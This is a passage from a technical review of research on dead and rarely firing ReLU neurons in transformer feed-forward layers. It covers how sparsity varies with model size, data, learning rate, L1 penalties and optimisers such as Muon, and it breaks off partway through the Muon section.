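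Because the layer has no dead neurons, its sparsity comes entirely from neurons that are inactive most of the time. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that sparsity does not mean many neurons can be removed, since the few neurons each input needs vary from input to input.

A larger probe set could not change this result, and a smaller one would change it only slightly. On the 8,192 tokens that Wild and Anderson used, a neuron that fires on 0.001% of tokens would have a 92% chance of looking dead, assuming independent firings. But a neuron that fires on more than 1% of tokens would almost certainly fire at least once, so only the rest, at most about 31 of the 3,072 neurons, could look dead. By contrast, Singh and Sajjad found that 23.35% of the neurons in the first layer of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model were dead.

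Li and colleagues give figures for only one layer, though they write that the other layers behave in a qualitatively similar way. They also tested only one model size, the small T5-Base, whose hidden vectors are the same length as those of the 125M model, the smallest in the OPT family. Their count shows that a trained ReLU layer can be very sparse without dead neurons, but dead neurons could still become common in much larger models.

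### Wider models have more active neurons but a lower percentage

Li and colleagues varied T5's depth and width separately, keeping everything else fixed, to see how size affects sparsity. Deeper models were somewhat sparser. In a 32-layer model, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, while every layer of the shallower models had at least 1% active.

To test the effect of width, Li and colleagues changed only the number of neurons in each feed-forward layer. Wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number of them. In their table, the three largest standard T5 models have the same number of layers and the same token vector length of 1,024, but 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 neurons per layer. Among these, the larger models also tend to be sparser.

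Sparsity depends on both the fraction of neurons that are dead and how often the others fire, so a wider layer can reach the same sparsity in different ways, as this hypothetical example shows.

| | Original layer | Wider layer, none dead | Wider layer, half dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3,072 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Dead neurons | 0 | 0 | 6,144 |
| Mean activation frequency of living neurons | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
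| Neurons active on an average token | 92 | 184 | 184 |
| Share active on an average token | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Both wider layers show the pattern Li and colleagues observed, with a lower percentage but a higher number of active neurons than the original layer. Yet every neuron in one of them works but fires half as often, while half of the neurons in the other are dead. The higher number rules out only the extreme case in which all the added neurons are dead and the original ones behave as before, because the number would then have stayed at 92.

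So the finding that larger models fire more sparsely does not show whether they have more or fewer dead neurons, and Li and colleagues counted dead neurons at only one size. The most informative model on which to repeat their count would be the 11-billion-parameter T5, where each feed-forward layer has 64 times as many neurons as the token's vector has coordinates. In OPT, that ratio is 4 at every size.

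### Is the training data responsible?

So few neurons might fire because natural text and images are full of regularities, and a model might need only a few neurons to represent each input. Li and colleagues tested this and two related ideas by corrupting the training data.

The experiment used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The model was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. It normally uses GELU, but the experiment used ReLU instead so that exact zeros could be counted. This change lowered accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. With ordinary training, 6.3% of neurons were active on average.

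The first experiment replaced varying proportions of the labels with random ones. The share of active neurons fell as the proportion of random labels rose to 70%, although it should have risen if meaningful labels caused sparsity. With entirely random labels, the first five layers were sparser than in ordinary training and the other seven were denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

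In the second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced every image with random pixels, so the images had no structure to learn. The first four layers became sparser and the last few became denser, but again no layer's density reached 10%.

A model with many parameters could still have memorised those random examples, and sparsity might come from this spare capacity. The third experiment removed that possibility by generating new random images with new random labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same example twice. This had the largest effect, raising the active share in some middle layers to between 10% and 20%, although the first four layers were still sparser than normal.

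Even 20% is far below the 50% at the start of training. The data affect how sparse each layer becomes, but none of the three explanations accounts for most of the fall. Li and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from the training process itself.

This evidence comes from image models and covers only the average share of active neurons. It does not include the number of dead neurons in the models trained on random data, so some of that sparsity may have come from neurons that had stopped firing altogether.

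### The gradient at the start of training

Li and colleagues back up their suggestion with a short theorem. Consider a network whose output is f = Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ) vⱼ, where pⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j and vⱼ its output weights. Let y be the target and ½‖f − y‖² the error. For a neuron i that fires, the gradient with respect to its pre-activation, and the average of that gradient over random output weights, are:

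∂/∂pᵢ ½‖f − y‖² = (f − y)·vᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(pⱼ)(vⱼ·vᵢ) − y·vᵢ

E[(f − y)·vᵢ] = pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖² > 0

The other two terms average to zero because the initial output weights have mean zero, are uncorrelated between neurons and are independent of the target. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers pᵢ when the gradient is positive.

Before a network has learned anything, each active neuron adds a random vector to the output. On average this increases the error, and the quickest way to reduce it is to make the neuron respond less. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the error measure used to train language models.

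The push is proportional to pᵢ, so if each token had its own pre-activation, training would shrink pᵢ towards zero without making it negative. But a neuron uses the same input weights for all tokens, so when training weakens its response to one token, it also weakens its response to similar tokens. If its response to one of those tokens was only slightly positive, it can fall below zero, where ReLU blocks the gradient from that token.

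For another activation function σ with slope σ′, the same derivation gives an average gradient of σ(pᵢ)σ′(pᵢ)E‖vᵢ‖². Sigmoid has positive values and a positive slope everywhere, so the push is downward at every pᵢ. Tanh is negative for negative inputs, so the push is towards zero from both sides. This fits what Li and colleagues saw in BERT. The pre-activations were distributed much the same with sigmoid as with ReLU, but with tanh the distribution was different and the network did not become sparse.

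The theorem holds only at initialisation. Once training makes the output weights depend on the targets, the last term, y·vᵢ, need not average to zero. If a neuron's output vector moves the prediction closer to the target on certain tokens, the gradient on those tokens can turn negative, and training then strengthens the neuron's response. This could keep neurons alive after the initial push. The theorem also applies only to a ReLU layer directly before the final output, whereas most feed-forward layers in a transformer have many layers above them.

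Li and colleagues also trained networks of this simple kind, with a single hidden layer of 32 to 131,072 neurons, on an endless supply of random images and labels. The share of active neurons fell close to zero. This is unsurprising given the theorem, since there is nothing to learn and every active neuron only adds noise. But in the vision transformer, the same kind of data made the middle layers denser, so the simple explanation does not fully apply to deep networks.

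The effect of width in the small network depended on the data. On images of handwritten digits, wider networks were sparser. On a fixed set of random images, the active share first rose with width and then fell, peaking at about the point where the network had just enough neurons to fit the data. Larger learning rates also made the network sparser. If learning rate had the same effect in OPT, it would have worked against any increase in sparsity with size, because the larger OPT models had lower peak learning rates.

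### Does sparsity grow with size in other models?

Four later studies measured sparsity in other models, mostly to find out how much computation the models could skip. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the largest OPT models, and Mirzadeh and colleagues measured three smaller ones. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) used models trained for the study at several sizes. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared three recent model families whose activations have no exact zeros. None gives the share of dead neurons among its main results.

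| Study | Models | Which neurons count as inactive on a token | Change in sparsity with size | Dead neurons counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | OPT 30B, 66B and 175B | Those with a small output | No trend reported | No |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | OPT 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | Those at exactly zero | Very small increase | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Own models, 0.1B to 2.4B | Those the model can omit with a 1% rise in perplexity | Very weak; direction depends on the activation function | No |
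| Szatkowski and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1/3.2, Qwen2.5 | Those the model can omit while keeping 99% of its accuracy | Tends to increase | No |

#### The OPT models

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 96% of hidden values were zero in the 1.3B and 2.7B OPT models, compared with 97% in the 6.7B model. Multiplying the remaining shares by the width of each layer gives about 330, 410 and 490 active neurons per layer. Even allowing for rounding, the 6.7B model has more active neurons than the 1.3B model, though they make up a slightly smaller percentage of each layer, as in the larger T5 model.

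Sparsity is a poor way to detect dead neurons in a model that is already very sparse, because a change of one percentage point could hide a large change in the dead fraction. Suppose 4% of a model's neurons are active on an average token and none are dead. If a quarter of all its neurons died and the others kept firing as often as before, the active share would fall to 3%, and sparsity would rise only from 96% to 97%.

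A model's family can affect its sparsity far more than its size does. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the smooth activation functions of Falcon 7B and Llama 7B with ReLU and trained both models further. Falcon reached 94% sparsity and Llama only 62%, although both are almost the same size as OPT 6.7B. Their pre-activations changed little during this extra training, so the difference mostly comes from the models' original training and design.

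Liu and colleagues ran each input twice through the 30B, 66B and 175B OPT models. In the first pass, they recorded which neurons and attention heads produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. The models performed about as well with up to 95% of the feed-forward neurons left out. This figure measures how many neurons a model can do without on a given input, which need not equal the share that output exactly zero. The neurons left out also differ between inputs, and Liu and colleagues point out that parameters one example does not use might be used by others.

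Liu and colleagues came close to measuring dead neurons when they looked at batches of inputs. They define union sparsity as the share of neurons that no input in the batch uses. If the batch were as large as a probe set and "uses" meant "fires", union sparsity would be the dead fraction. However, they report it only for different batch sizes and with their own selection of neurons. They found that the number of neurons in use grew more slowly than the batch, and took this as a sign that the inputs use some neurons much more than others.

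But growth would slow even if every neuron were equally likely to be active. If a random 5% of neurons were active on each input, a batch of 16 inputs would use about 56% of them, rather than the 80% that linear growth would give. The measured curve shows that some neurons are rarely or never active only if it stays below this random one.

Voita and colleagues did not study the 175B model, but another result from Liu and colleagues may hint that it has dead neurons. To save time, they trained small networks to predict which neurons an input would need. These predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers but only about 93% in the last ones. Many dead neurons in the early layers would produce this pattern, because a dead neuron is trivial to predict. The evidence is weak, though, since neurons that respond to a single word would also be easy to predict.

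#### Models trained for the comparison

Luo and colleagues ran the most controlled test of the effect of model size. They trained models with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion parameters, one set with ReLU and one with SiLU, and kept the ratio of width to depth similar. All the models have gated feed-forward layers, which compute two projections of the token's vector, apply the activation function to one and multiply the result by the other. A neuron in these layers can fire strongly and still contribute almost nothing if its value in the second projection is near zero.

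Their measure of sparsity therefore looks at each neuron's contribution to the layer's output:

1. For each token, calculate the length of the vector that each neuron adds to the output.
2. Leave out the neurons whose vectors are shorter than a threshold, choosing each layer's threshold so that the omission causes the same relative error in every layer.
3. Increase that error until the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, is 1% higher than with all neurons.

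The activation ratio is the share of neurons that remain. In the 0.8B ReLU model, it was 61% lower than the share of nonzero values, so most of the neurons that fired on a token contributed too little to matter.

Training length affected the two activation functions in opposite ways. With D as the amount of training data, the activation ratio A followed these curves, where A₀, b, c and α are fitted separately for each model:

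- ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)
- SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

With more training, ReLU models became sparser as A fell toward a limit A₀, while SiLU models became less sparse as A rose toward its limit.

Model size had little effect on the limit. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, it fell by 2.7 percentage points for SiLU models and rose by 1.7 for ReLU models, so the larger ReLU models were, if anything, slightly less sparse. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, had a limit of 6.48%, close to those of the smaller models.

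This appears to disagree with the T5 results. A difference in model shape is the more likely reason, since Li and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers, while Luo and colleagues scaled whole models in roughly fixed proportions. Unequal training is an unlikely reason. Luo and colleagues found that larger models approach their sparsity limit more slowly, so a large ReLU model that stops training too early should look denser, but the large T5 models were sparser. The studies also measured sparsity differently, and Luo and colleagues covered a much narrower range of sizes.

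Sparsity also depended on model shape in Luo and colleagues' own experiments. They trained 0.1B ReLU models with nine different ratios of width (token vector length) to depth (number of layers). The activation ratio rose linearly until the width-to-depth ratio reached about 114, then stayed around 8%, so deep, narrow models were the sparsest. In OPT, the width-to-depth ratio goes from 64 in the 125M model to 144 in the 66B model. If the result applied to OPT, this change in shape would have made the larger models denser.

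Of the four studies, this one also has the data closest to a count of dead neurons. Luo and colleagues compared how activation frequencies were distributed across neurons on four kinds of training text, and the distributions looked similar at every model size. A steep rise in the dead fraction between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters should have changed the lower end of these distributions. However, they are similar on average, and Luo and colleagues note exceptions in certain layers. In OPT, the dead neurons are concentrated in some of the early layers, so an average over the whole model could hide them. Luo and colleagues mention dead neurons only as a possibility, when they suggest that some neurons may not specialise in anything.

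*ProSparse* (2024) also reports sparsity figures with no clear size trend. Its method replaces a model's activation function with ReLU, then adds a penalty for activity during further training. This produced sparsity of 89.32% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 88.80% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Because the penalty itself reduces activity, these figures are weak evidence of how size affects sparsity in ordinary training.

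#### Recent models without exact zeros

Counting exact zeros doesn't work for models with SiLU or GELU, so Szatkowski and colleagues asked how many of the smallest values they could remove without harming the model. Their top-p rule keeps the largest values in a vector until their absolute sizes add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

For example, suppose a vector has the entries 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, whose absolute values add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps 5 and −3 and removes the other three, for a sparsity of 60%. Szatkowski and colleagues lowered p step by step and measured accuracy on nine benchmarks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

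Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity tended to increase with size in Gemma 3, which they tested from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and in the Llama and Qwen models. They attribute deviations from this trend to uneven changes in depth and width, especially in Qwen, and caution that size alone does not determine a model's sparsity. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between benchmarks, and the larger Gemma models tolerated more sparsity after training to follow instructions, which does not change the number of parameters.

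For Gemma and Llama models, Szatkowski and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the hidden vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, and divided it by the number of entries in each vector. This relative rank fell as models grew. Dead neurons would lower it, because they add entries that don't vary, but so would neurons that all fire together.

Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to the OPT finding, but it concerns one token at a time. The neurons that top-p removes on one token may be the most important on the next. Critical sparsity can also rise because a larger model tolerates small errors better, even if its neurons are just as active.

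The same rule could be used to look for a counterpart to dead neurons in these models. A researcher would fix p at the critical level, run a large probe set through each model and find the neurons that top-p does not keep on any token. Comparing their share across the four sizes of Gemma 3 would show whether the neurons in the tail are rarely or never needed.

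## When neurons fall silent during training

The counts of dead neurons in OPT and T5 come from finished models, so they cannot show whether a silent neuron ever fired, when it stopped, or whether the model lost anything as a result. Wild and Anderson studied all three questions in a model small enough to train repeatedly. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, tracked dead neurons throughout the training of a larger model, which was trained with a penalty that discourages neurons from firing.

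### A six-layer model from the first batch to the last

Wild and Anderson's main model predicts the next token, as OPT does. Each of its six layers has 32,768 ReLU neurons, nearly as many as a layer of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. They trained it for a million steps on C4, the web text that Li and colleagues used for T5. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first 5,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve.

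In this study, a neuron counts as unused if it stays silent on a batch of 8,192 tokens, a much looser standard than silence on 20 million tokens. An unused neuron may still be learning, because those 8,192 tokens are only one processor's share of the text in a training step. The neuron may fire on another processor's share and get a gradient there.

The table gives the share of neurons that fired at least once in the first batch, the shares that had turned off or on by the end of training, and the share in use at the end. Layer 0 is the first layer.

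| Layer | In use in first batch | Turned off | Turned on | In use at end | Active on an average token at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 13.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 79.3% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 71.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 95.6% | 3.0% |

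Layer 0 has about 28,400 unused neurons at the end of training. Fewer than 1,000 of them were silent in the first batch, so nearly all of them stopped firing later.

More neurons start out silent in the higher layers. All layers are initialized the same way, so Wild and Anderson infer that the untrained layers below shift the input in a way that silences neurons. This could happen if the token vectors acquire a large common component. A neuron whose input weights point against that component would then get a negative result on every token.

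About 98% of the last-layer neurons that were silent in the first batch were in use by the end of training, compared with less than 2% in layer 0. One possible reason is that the last layer's input keeps changing as the five blocks below it learn, while layer 0 has only the token embeddings and one attention layer beneath it. Wild and Anderson also suggest that higher layers may benefit more from extra neurons. They estimate that about 5% of a layer's neurons are silent at the start and never turn on, and think better starting weights might make use of them, though they did not try any.

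The small batch matters less for layer 0 than for the other layers. Wild and Anderson also counted the neurons that fire at least once in a single sequence of 512 tokens. In layer 0, 12.2% of neurons do, and only 13.3% fire at least once across all 16 sequences in the batch. Nearly the same neurons fire in every sequence, so more text would probably add few new ones. In layer 3, the share rises from 54.2% to 73.0%, and many of the remaining neurons would presumably fire in a larger sample.

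### The surviving neurons in layer 0 fire often

In OPT, the living neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead ones. Layer 0 of the six-layer model shows the reverse. Among its neurons that fire at least once in a given sequence, the median neuron fires on 13.5% of the tokens, and the top tenth fire on at least 94.6%. In layer 4, the median neuron in this group fires on 0.5% of the tokens, and the top tenth fire on at least 3.7%.

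The small batch can't explain this difference. Even if every neuron in layer 0 turned out to be alive in a larger sample, the layer's neurons would still fire on 4.1% of tokens on average. The average in layers 4 and 5 is about 3%, and a larger sample could only lower it.

Dead neurons in the OPT models may be the low end of a continuous range of activation frequencies. This interpretation fits layer 0 less well, because most of its neurons are silent while a small group is active in almost every sequence.

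Wild and Anderson propose that the layers differ in how they represent tokens, an idea they call feature specificity. At one extreme, a layer describes every token with the same small set of neurons and varies only how strongly each one fires. At the other, each neuron represents a yes-or-no feature that applies to few tokens. This second kind of layer would need more neurons, because a yes-or-no value carries less information than a continuous one. They place layer 0 near the shared-set extreme and the last two layers near the yes-or-no extreme.

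The idea fits the measurements well, but Wild and Anderson derived it from those same measurements and did not examine what individual neurons respond to. It also does not hold for OPT, where Voita and colleagues found many early-layer neurons that detect single words, a nearly yes-or-no feature.

### Most neurons turn off in one short period

Very few neurons turned off in the first 8,000 steps. The number of inactive neurons then rose steeply, especially in layer 0, and the share in use settled in every layer by step 50,000. Layers 1 and 2 also lost neurons in this period but partly recovered. As layer 0 lost neurons, its remaining ones fired on more and more tokens. In the other layers, the typical neuron was firing less often.

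Few neurons turned off in the first 8,000 steps, even though those steps included the peak learning rate. Wild and Anderson use this timing to challenge the usual explanation that neurons die by accident. In that explanation, an unusual batch causes a large update that makes a neuron's pre-activation negative on every token, and without a gradient the neuron stays silent. Wild and Anderson argue that such accidents should occur at a similar rate throughout training, or at least become more common as the learning rate rises.

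The contrast in learning rates is smaller than this suggests. If the cosine decay runs over the full million steps, the learning rate at step 50,000 is still 99.5% of its peak. It barely changed while neurons were turning off, and it was still near its peak when they began turning off more slowly, so its level alone cannot explain when neurons turn off.

Accidents could still play a part if training first makes neurons vulnerable. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens may need a much smaller push to go silent than one that fires on half of them. The share of neurons active per token did fall early in training, as the gradient theorem of Li and colleagues suggests it should. But it fell first in the last layer, which lost only 3.8% of its neurons, and only later in the lower layers, so rare firing alone does not explain why layer 0 lost so many.

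Dufort-Labbé and colleagues give more weight to noise. They trained ResNet-18, an image network with 3,904 convolutional filters, on a set of small photographs and treated each filter as a neuron. The number of inactive neurons jumped early in training, and very few recovered. More died at high learning rates and with stronger regularisation, which pushes weights to stay small or simple. In their account, noisy data or an overly large training step can make an active neuron inactive, and the reverse change is less likely. Because they also saw a sudden early rise, the timing of the rise in Wild and Anderson's model does not rule out noise as a cause.

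### Removing the unused neurons

If unused neurons might become useful later, removing them permanently should eventually harm the model. Wild and Anderson tested this at step 50,000. They ran one batch through the model and forced the neurons that stayed silent, about 30% of the total, to output zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. At the end of training, almost half of the unused neurons were in layer 0.

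They found no statistical difference in accuracy between models trained with and without this mask. When they instead masked the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

Some of the masked neurons would almost certainly have fired on other text, and the model did just as well without them. But random masking is a lenient comparison, because about 70% of the neurons it removes are in use. A stricter comparison would have masked the active neurons that fired least often, to test whether the model can do without those too.

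#### Retraining with narrower layers

The masking result suggests that the model has more neurons than it needs. Wild and Anderson checked this by training a standard model, counting the neurons in use in each layer at the end, and then training a new model with only that many in each layer.

| Layer | Neurons available, first model | In use | Neurons available, second model | In use | Share in use, first and second model |
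|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 7,455 | 7,455 | 1,364 | 22.7%, 18.2% |
| 1 | 32,768 | 24,807 | 24,807 | 18,529 | 75.7%, 74.6% |
| 2 | 32,768 | 22,743 | 22,743 | 16,079 | 69.4%, 70.6% |
| 3 | 32,768 | 24,478 | 24,478 | 19,455 | 74.7%, 79.4% |
| 4 | 32,768 | 27,926 | 27,926 | 24,171 | 85.2%, 86.5% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 32,200 | 32,200 | 31,730 | 98.2%, 98.5% |

The second model left a similar share of each layer unused, and it performed substantially worse than the first. If the first model's unused neurons had been pure surplus, the second would have used nearly all of its neurons and performed about as well.

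So unused neurons can be removed at step 50,000 without hurting performance, but a model that starts with fewer neurons performs worse. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of random starting weights can develop into neurons that are useful to a given layer. A wider layer starts with more of these, and the rest can be removed once training has separated the two groups. The narrower model was trained from scratch, so it had fewer candidates. To test this, one could train a narrow model from the starting weights of the neurons that survived in the wider one. If the explanation is right, few of them should fall silent.

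If the usable fraction of neurons were fixed, that alone would not make the dead fraction grow with model size. A layer twice as wide would have twice as many unused neurons, but the same percentage of them.

### The effect of the learning rate

Wild and Anderson also trained the six-layer model at four peak learning rates. The table shows the share of neurons in use at the end of training.

| Layer | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 (standard) | 0.005 |
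|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4% | 24.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 93.4% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 55.8% | 63.5% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| All | 77.2% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

The effect of large updates evidently depends on the layer. Layer 0 has the smallest share of neurons in use at every learning rate. Its share falls by almost two-thirds between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, as expected if large updates kill neurons, but is higher again at 0.005. In layer 2, the share rises with the learning rate throughout.

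Some of these differences may be due to chance. The first model in the retraining experiment used the standard settings, and 22.7% of its layer 0 neurons were in use at the end, compared with 13.3% here. Because these two apparently equivalent runs differ by about nine points, only the result at 0.001 clearly stands out in layer 0. In the other layers, the same two runs differ by at most about four points, so the opposite trend in layer 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

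Wild and Anderson chose 0.003 because it gave the best performance. Of the four models, the one with this value also had the most unused neurons in layer 0, so a large share of unused neurons does not necessarily mean that training went badly.

Lower learning rates tended to leave fewer neurons unused. The larger OPT models were trained with lower learning rates, so learning rate is unlikely to explain their extra dead neurons. The sparsity of Li and colleagues' small networks supports the same conclusion.

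### Wider layers and deeper models

The experiments most relevant to model size varied one dimension at a time. Wild and Anderson trained six-layer models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer. In wider layers, a smaller share of neurons was active on an average token, as Li and colleagues had found in T5. The share in use over the whole batch, which the T5 experiments did not measure, was also smaller.

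Wild and Anderson show these results as curves and do not give percentages. They suggest that a layer needs some minimum number of neurons to perform well, and that each neuron beyond that is worth less. This fits poorly with the retraining experiment. Layer 0 of the second model had less than a quarter of the original width, so a larger share of its neurons should have been in use, but the share was slightly smaller. Neither result is firm, because layer 0 varies so much between runs.

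The batch size may also account for some of the effect of width. If neurons in a wider layer fire less often, more of them will not fire at all in a sample of 8,192 tokens, even if none has stopped firing permanently. Assuming independent firings, a neuron that fires on average once every 4,000 tokens has about a 13% chance of appearing unused in one batch. If it fires half as often, the chance rises to about 36%.

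Greater depth had the opposite effect. Wild and Anderson compared models with 6, 10 and 14 layers, all with 16,384 neurons per layer. The share of neurons active on an average token showed no clear trend, but the share in use over a batch tended to rise with depth. A likely reason for this rise is that most of the added layers behave like the upper layers of the six-layer model, where few neurons are unused. One exception was layer 6 of the 14-layer model, which used a very small fraction of its neurons, much like layer 0.

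The 66B OPT model has feed-forward layers 12 times as wide as those of the 125M model, and about 5 times as many layers. Judging by Wild and Anderson's evidence, these changes should have opposite effects on the dead fraction of the whole model. The silent neurons are in roughly similar locations in OPT and the six-layer model, where about 45% of the neurons in the lower three layers are unused, compared with about 15% in the upper three.

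### Dead neurons under an L1 penalty

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, wanted to speed up language models with GPU code that skips zeros. The code can skip more work when a model produces more zeros, so they trained models to fire as little as possible. The models have 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and their gated feed-forward layers use ReLU and have 5,632 neurons each. Like Wild and Anderson, Cetin and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models.

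To reduce firing, they added an L1 penalty to the usual prediction error. With L layers, M tokens and N neurons per layer, the penalty is

λ · (1/L) Σₗ (1/(MN)) Σₘ Σₙ |hₗ[m, n]|

where hₗ[m, n] is the value of neuron n in layer l on token m, after the two projections have been multiplied. The number λ sets the strength. The penalty lowers a neuron's value unless the prediction error pushes back hard enough, and it can lower the gate's pre-activation until ReLU outputs zero. Li and colleagues' theorem describes a similar push, but only at the start of training, whereas this one lasts as long as the neuron fires.

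Cetin and colleagues call a neuron dead in a training step if it is never active on any of the step's text, which is just over a million tokens in 512 sequences. This is about 128 times as much text as Wild and Anderson's batch. Because the update uses only this text, a dead neuron gets no gradient from either the prediction error or the penalty in that step, though momentum from earlier steps can still change its weights for a while.

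These layers have no biases, so a neuron's gate is silent on every token only if all the token vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. Dead neurons therefore imply that the layer's inputs are lopsided, at least along the directions of those neurons' weights.

Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons per layer, or about 16%, were active on each token in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the strength Cetin and colleagues recommend, λ = 0.00002, only 29 were active, or about 0.5%. Prediction error rose by less than 2%, and average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks hardly changed. But more than 30% of the neurons were dead, and stronger penalties increased that share.

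The number of active neurons and the dead fraction settled after about 1,000 steps. In Wild and Anderson's model, which had no penalty, few neurons had turned off even by step 8,000. The step counts are not directly comparable because a step covers different amounts of text in the two studies, but the early deaths in the penalized model are consistent with a penalty that acts from the first step.

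Cetin and colleagues show the fraction of dead neurons without the penalty only in a plot. They also found that in their recommended 1.5B model, the first two layers are the least active and activity peaks later in the first half of the network. They measured activity as the number of neurons active per token, which does not show where the dead neurons are.

Activity is also much higher on the first few tokens of a sequence than on later ones. Some neurons may therefore count as alive only because they fire at the start of a text, like the neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT.

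### Two ways to keep neurons alive

Dead neurons might limit how sparse a model can become before it loses accuracy, so Cetin and colleagues tried two ways to prevent them. In the simpler one, they trained the 1.5B model without the penalty for 5,000 steps, then raised its strength steadily to 0.0003, fifteen times the recommended value, over the next 5,000 steps.

Their other method adds noise to the gate weights of dead neurons. After every training step, it replaces the input weights w of each dead neuron's gate with

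0.9 w + 0.1 ε

where ε is a vector of random numbers with the same spread as the starting weights. A neuron that stays dead for 22 steps in a row keeps less than a tenth of its original weights. Its weights thus keep changing direction until some token makes it fire.

| Training method | Penalty strength | Active neurons per layer | Dead neurons | Prediction error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
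| No penalty | 0 | 911 | No figure given | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Constant penalty | 0.00002 | 29 | Over 30% | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Constant penalty, noise for dead neurons | 0.00002 | 29 | Almost none | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Delayed penalty | 0.0003 | 108 | Almost none | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Both methods almost eliminated dead neurons. But with the delayed penalty, the number of active neurons rose during training and ended at 108, even though this penalty was much stronger. In early experiments, strengthening it further made training unstable.

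The delayed penalty also gives an indirect clue to the missing baseline. The model trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty and almost no neurons died, so ordinary training probably kills few neurons in this model, at least that early. If so, most of the 30% would be due to the penalty.

Adding noise left the model just as sparse and raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which Cetin and colleagues describe as a small boost. The prediction error did not improve, so the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Reactivating almost a third of the neurons seems to have made little difference to how well the model predicts text. This agrees with Wild and Anderson's masking experiment, where the model did just as well without its unused neurons.

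The revived neurons may also never have become useful. The penalty could silence a neuron soon after the noise revived it, and the next dose of noise could revive it again. Few neurons would then be dead at any given step, but many would be firing at random. Recording how long each revived neuron stays active would show whether this happens.

### Fewer active neurons in deeper models

Cetin and colleagues trained four model sizes with the recommended penalty. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest, and they conclude that larger models support sparsity better. All four models have the same width and differ in size only by their number of layers, which rises from 8 to 18, 28 and 38. The larger models also trained on more text, from about 10 billion tokens for the smallest to 42 billion for the largest.

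The formula averages over layers, so the same λ puts a weaker penalty on each neuron in a deeper model. In the 38-layer model, the penalty on each hidden value has about a fifth of the weight it has in the 8-layer model, yet fewer neurons are active. A stronger penalty on each neuron therefore does not explain the fall. A single layer may also matter less to the predictions of a deeper model, in which case even a weaker penalty could be enough to silence its neurons.

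As in T5, the fall in activity is not enough to determine the dead fraction. If 30% of the neurons in the smallest model were dead, the share in the largest could be about 57%, with the living neurons firing as often as in the smallest model, or still 30%, with them firing 38% less often. Cetin and colleagues give the dead fraction only for the 1.5B model. They also do not discuss the effect of widening layers, which left a larger share of neurons unused in Wild and Anderson's experiments.

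## Dead neurons in models trained with the Muon optimiser

Wild and Anderson trained their models with AdamW, as did Cetin and colleagues. Many developers now use a newer optimiser, Muon, including for some of the largest language models. In June 2026, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues at Tilde Research argued in *Aurora* that Muon can leave many feed-forward neurons permanently weak. They found such neurons in two released models, and their own models had none when they changed how Muon updates each neuron.

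### What Muon does to a weight matrix

The input weights of a feed-forward layer form a matrix W, with one row for each of the layer's m neurons and one column for each of the n entries in a token's vector. W is usually tall, with m several times n. During training, the optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients for W, called the momentum M, which has the same shape.

Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition, M = PΣQᵀ. The columns of P and Q have length one and are at right angles to each other. Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, which measure how strong M is along each of n directions. Muon sets all the singular values to one and takes a step with what remains:

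W ← W − η PQᵀ

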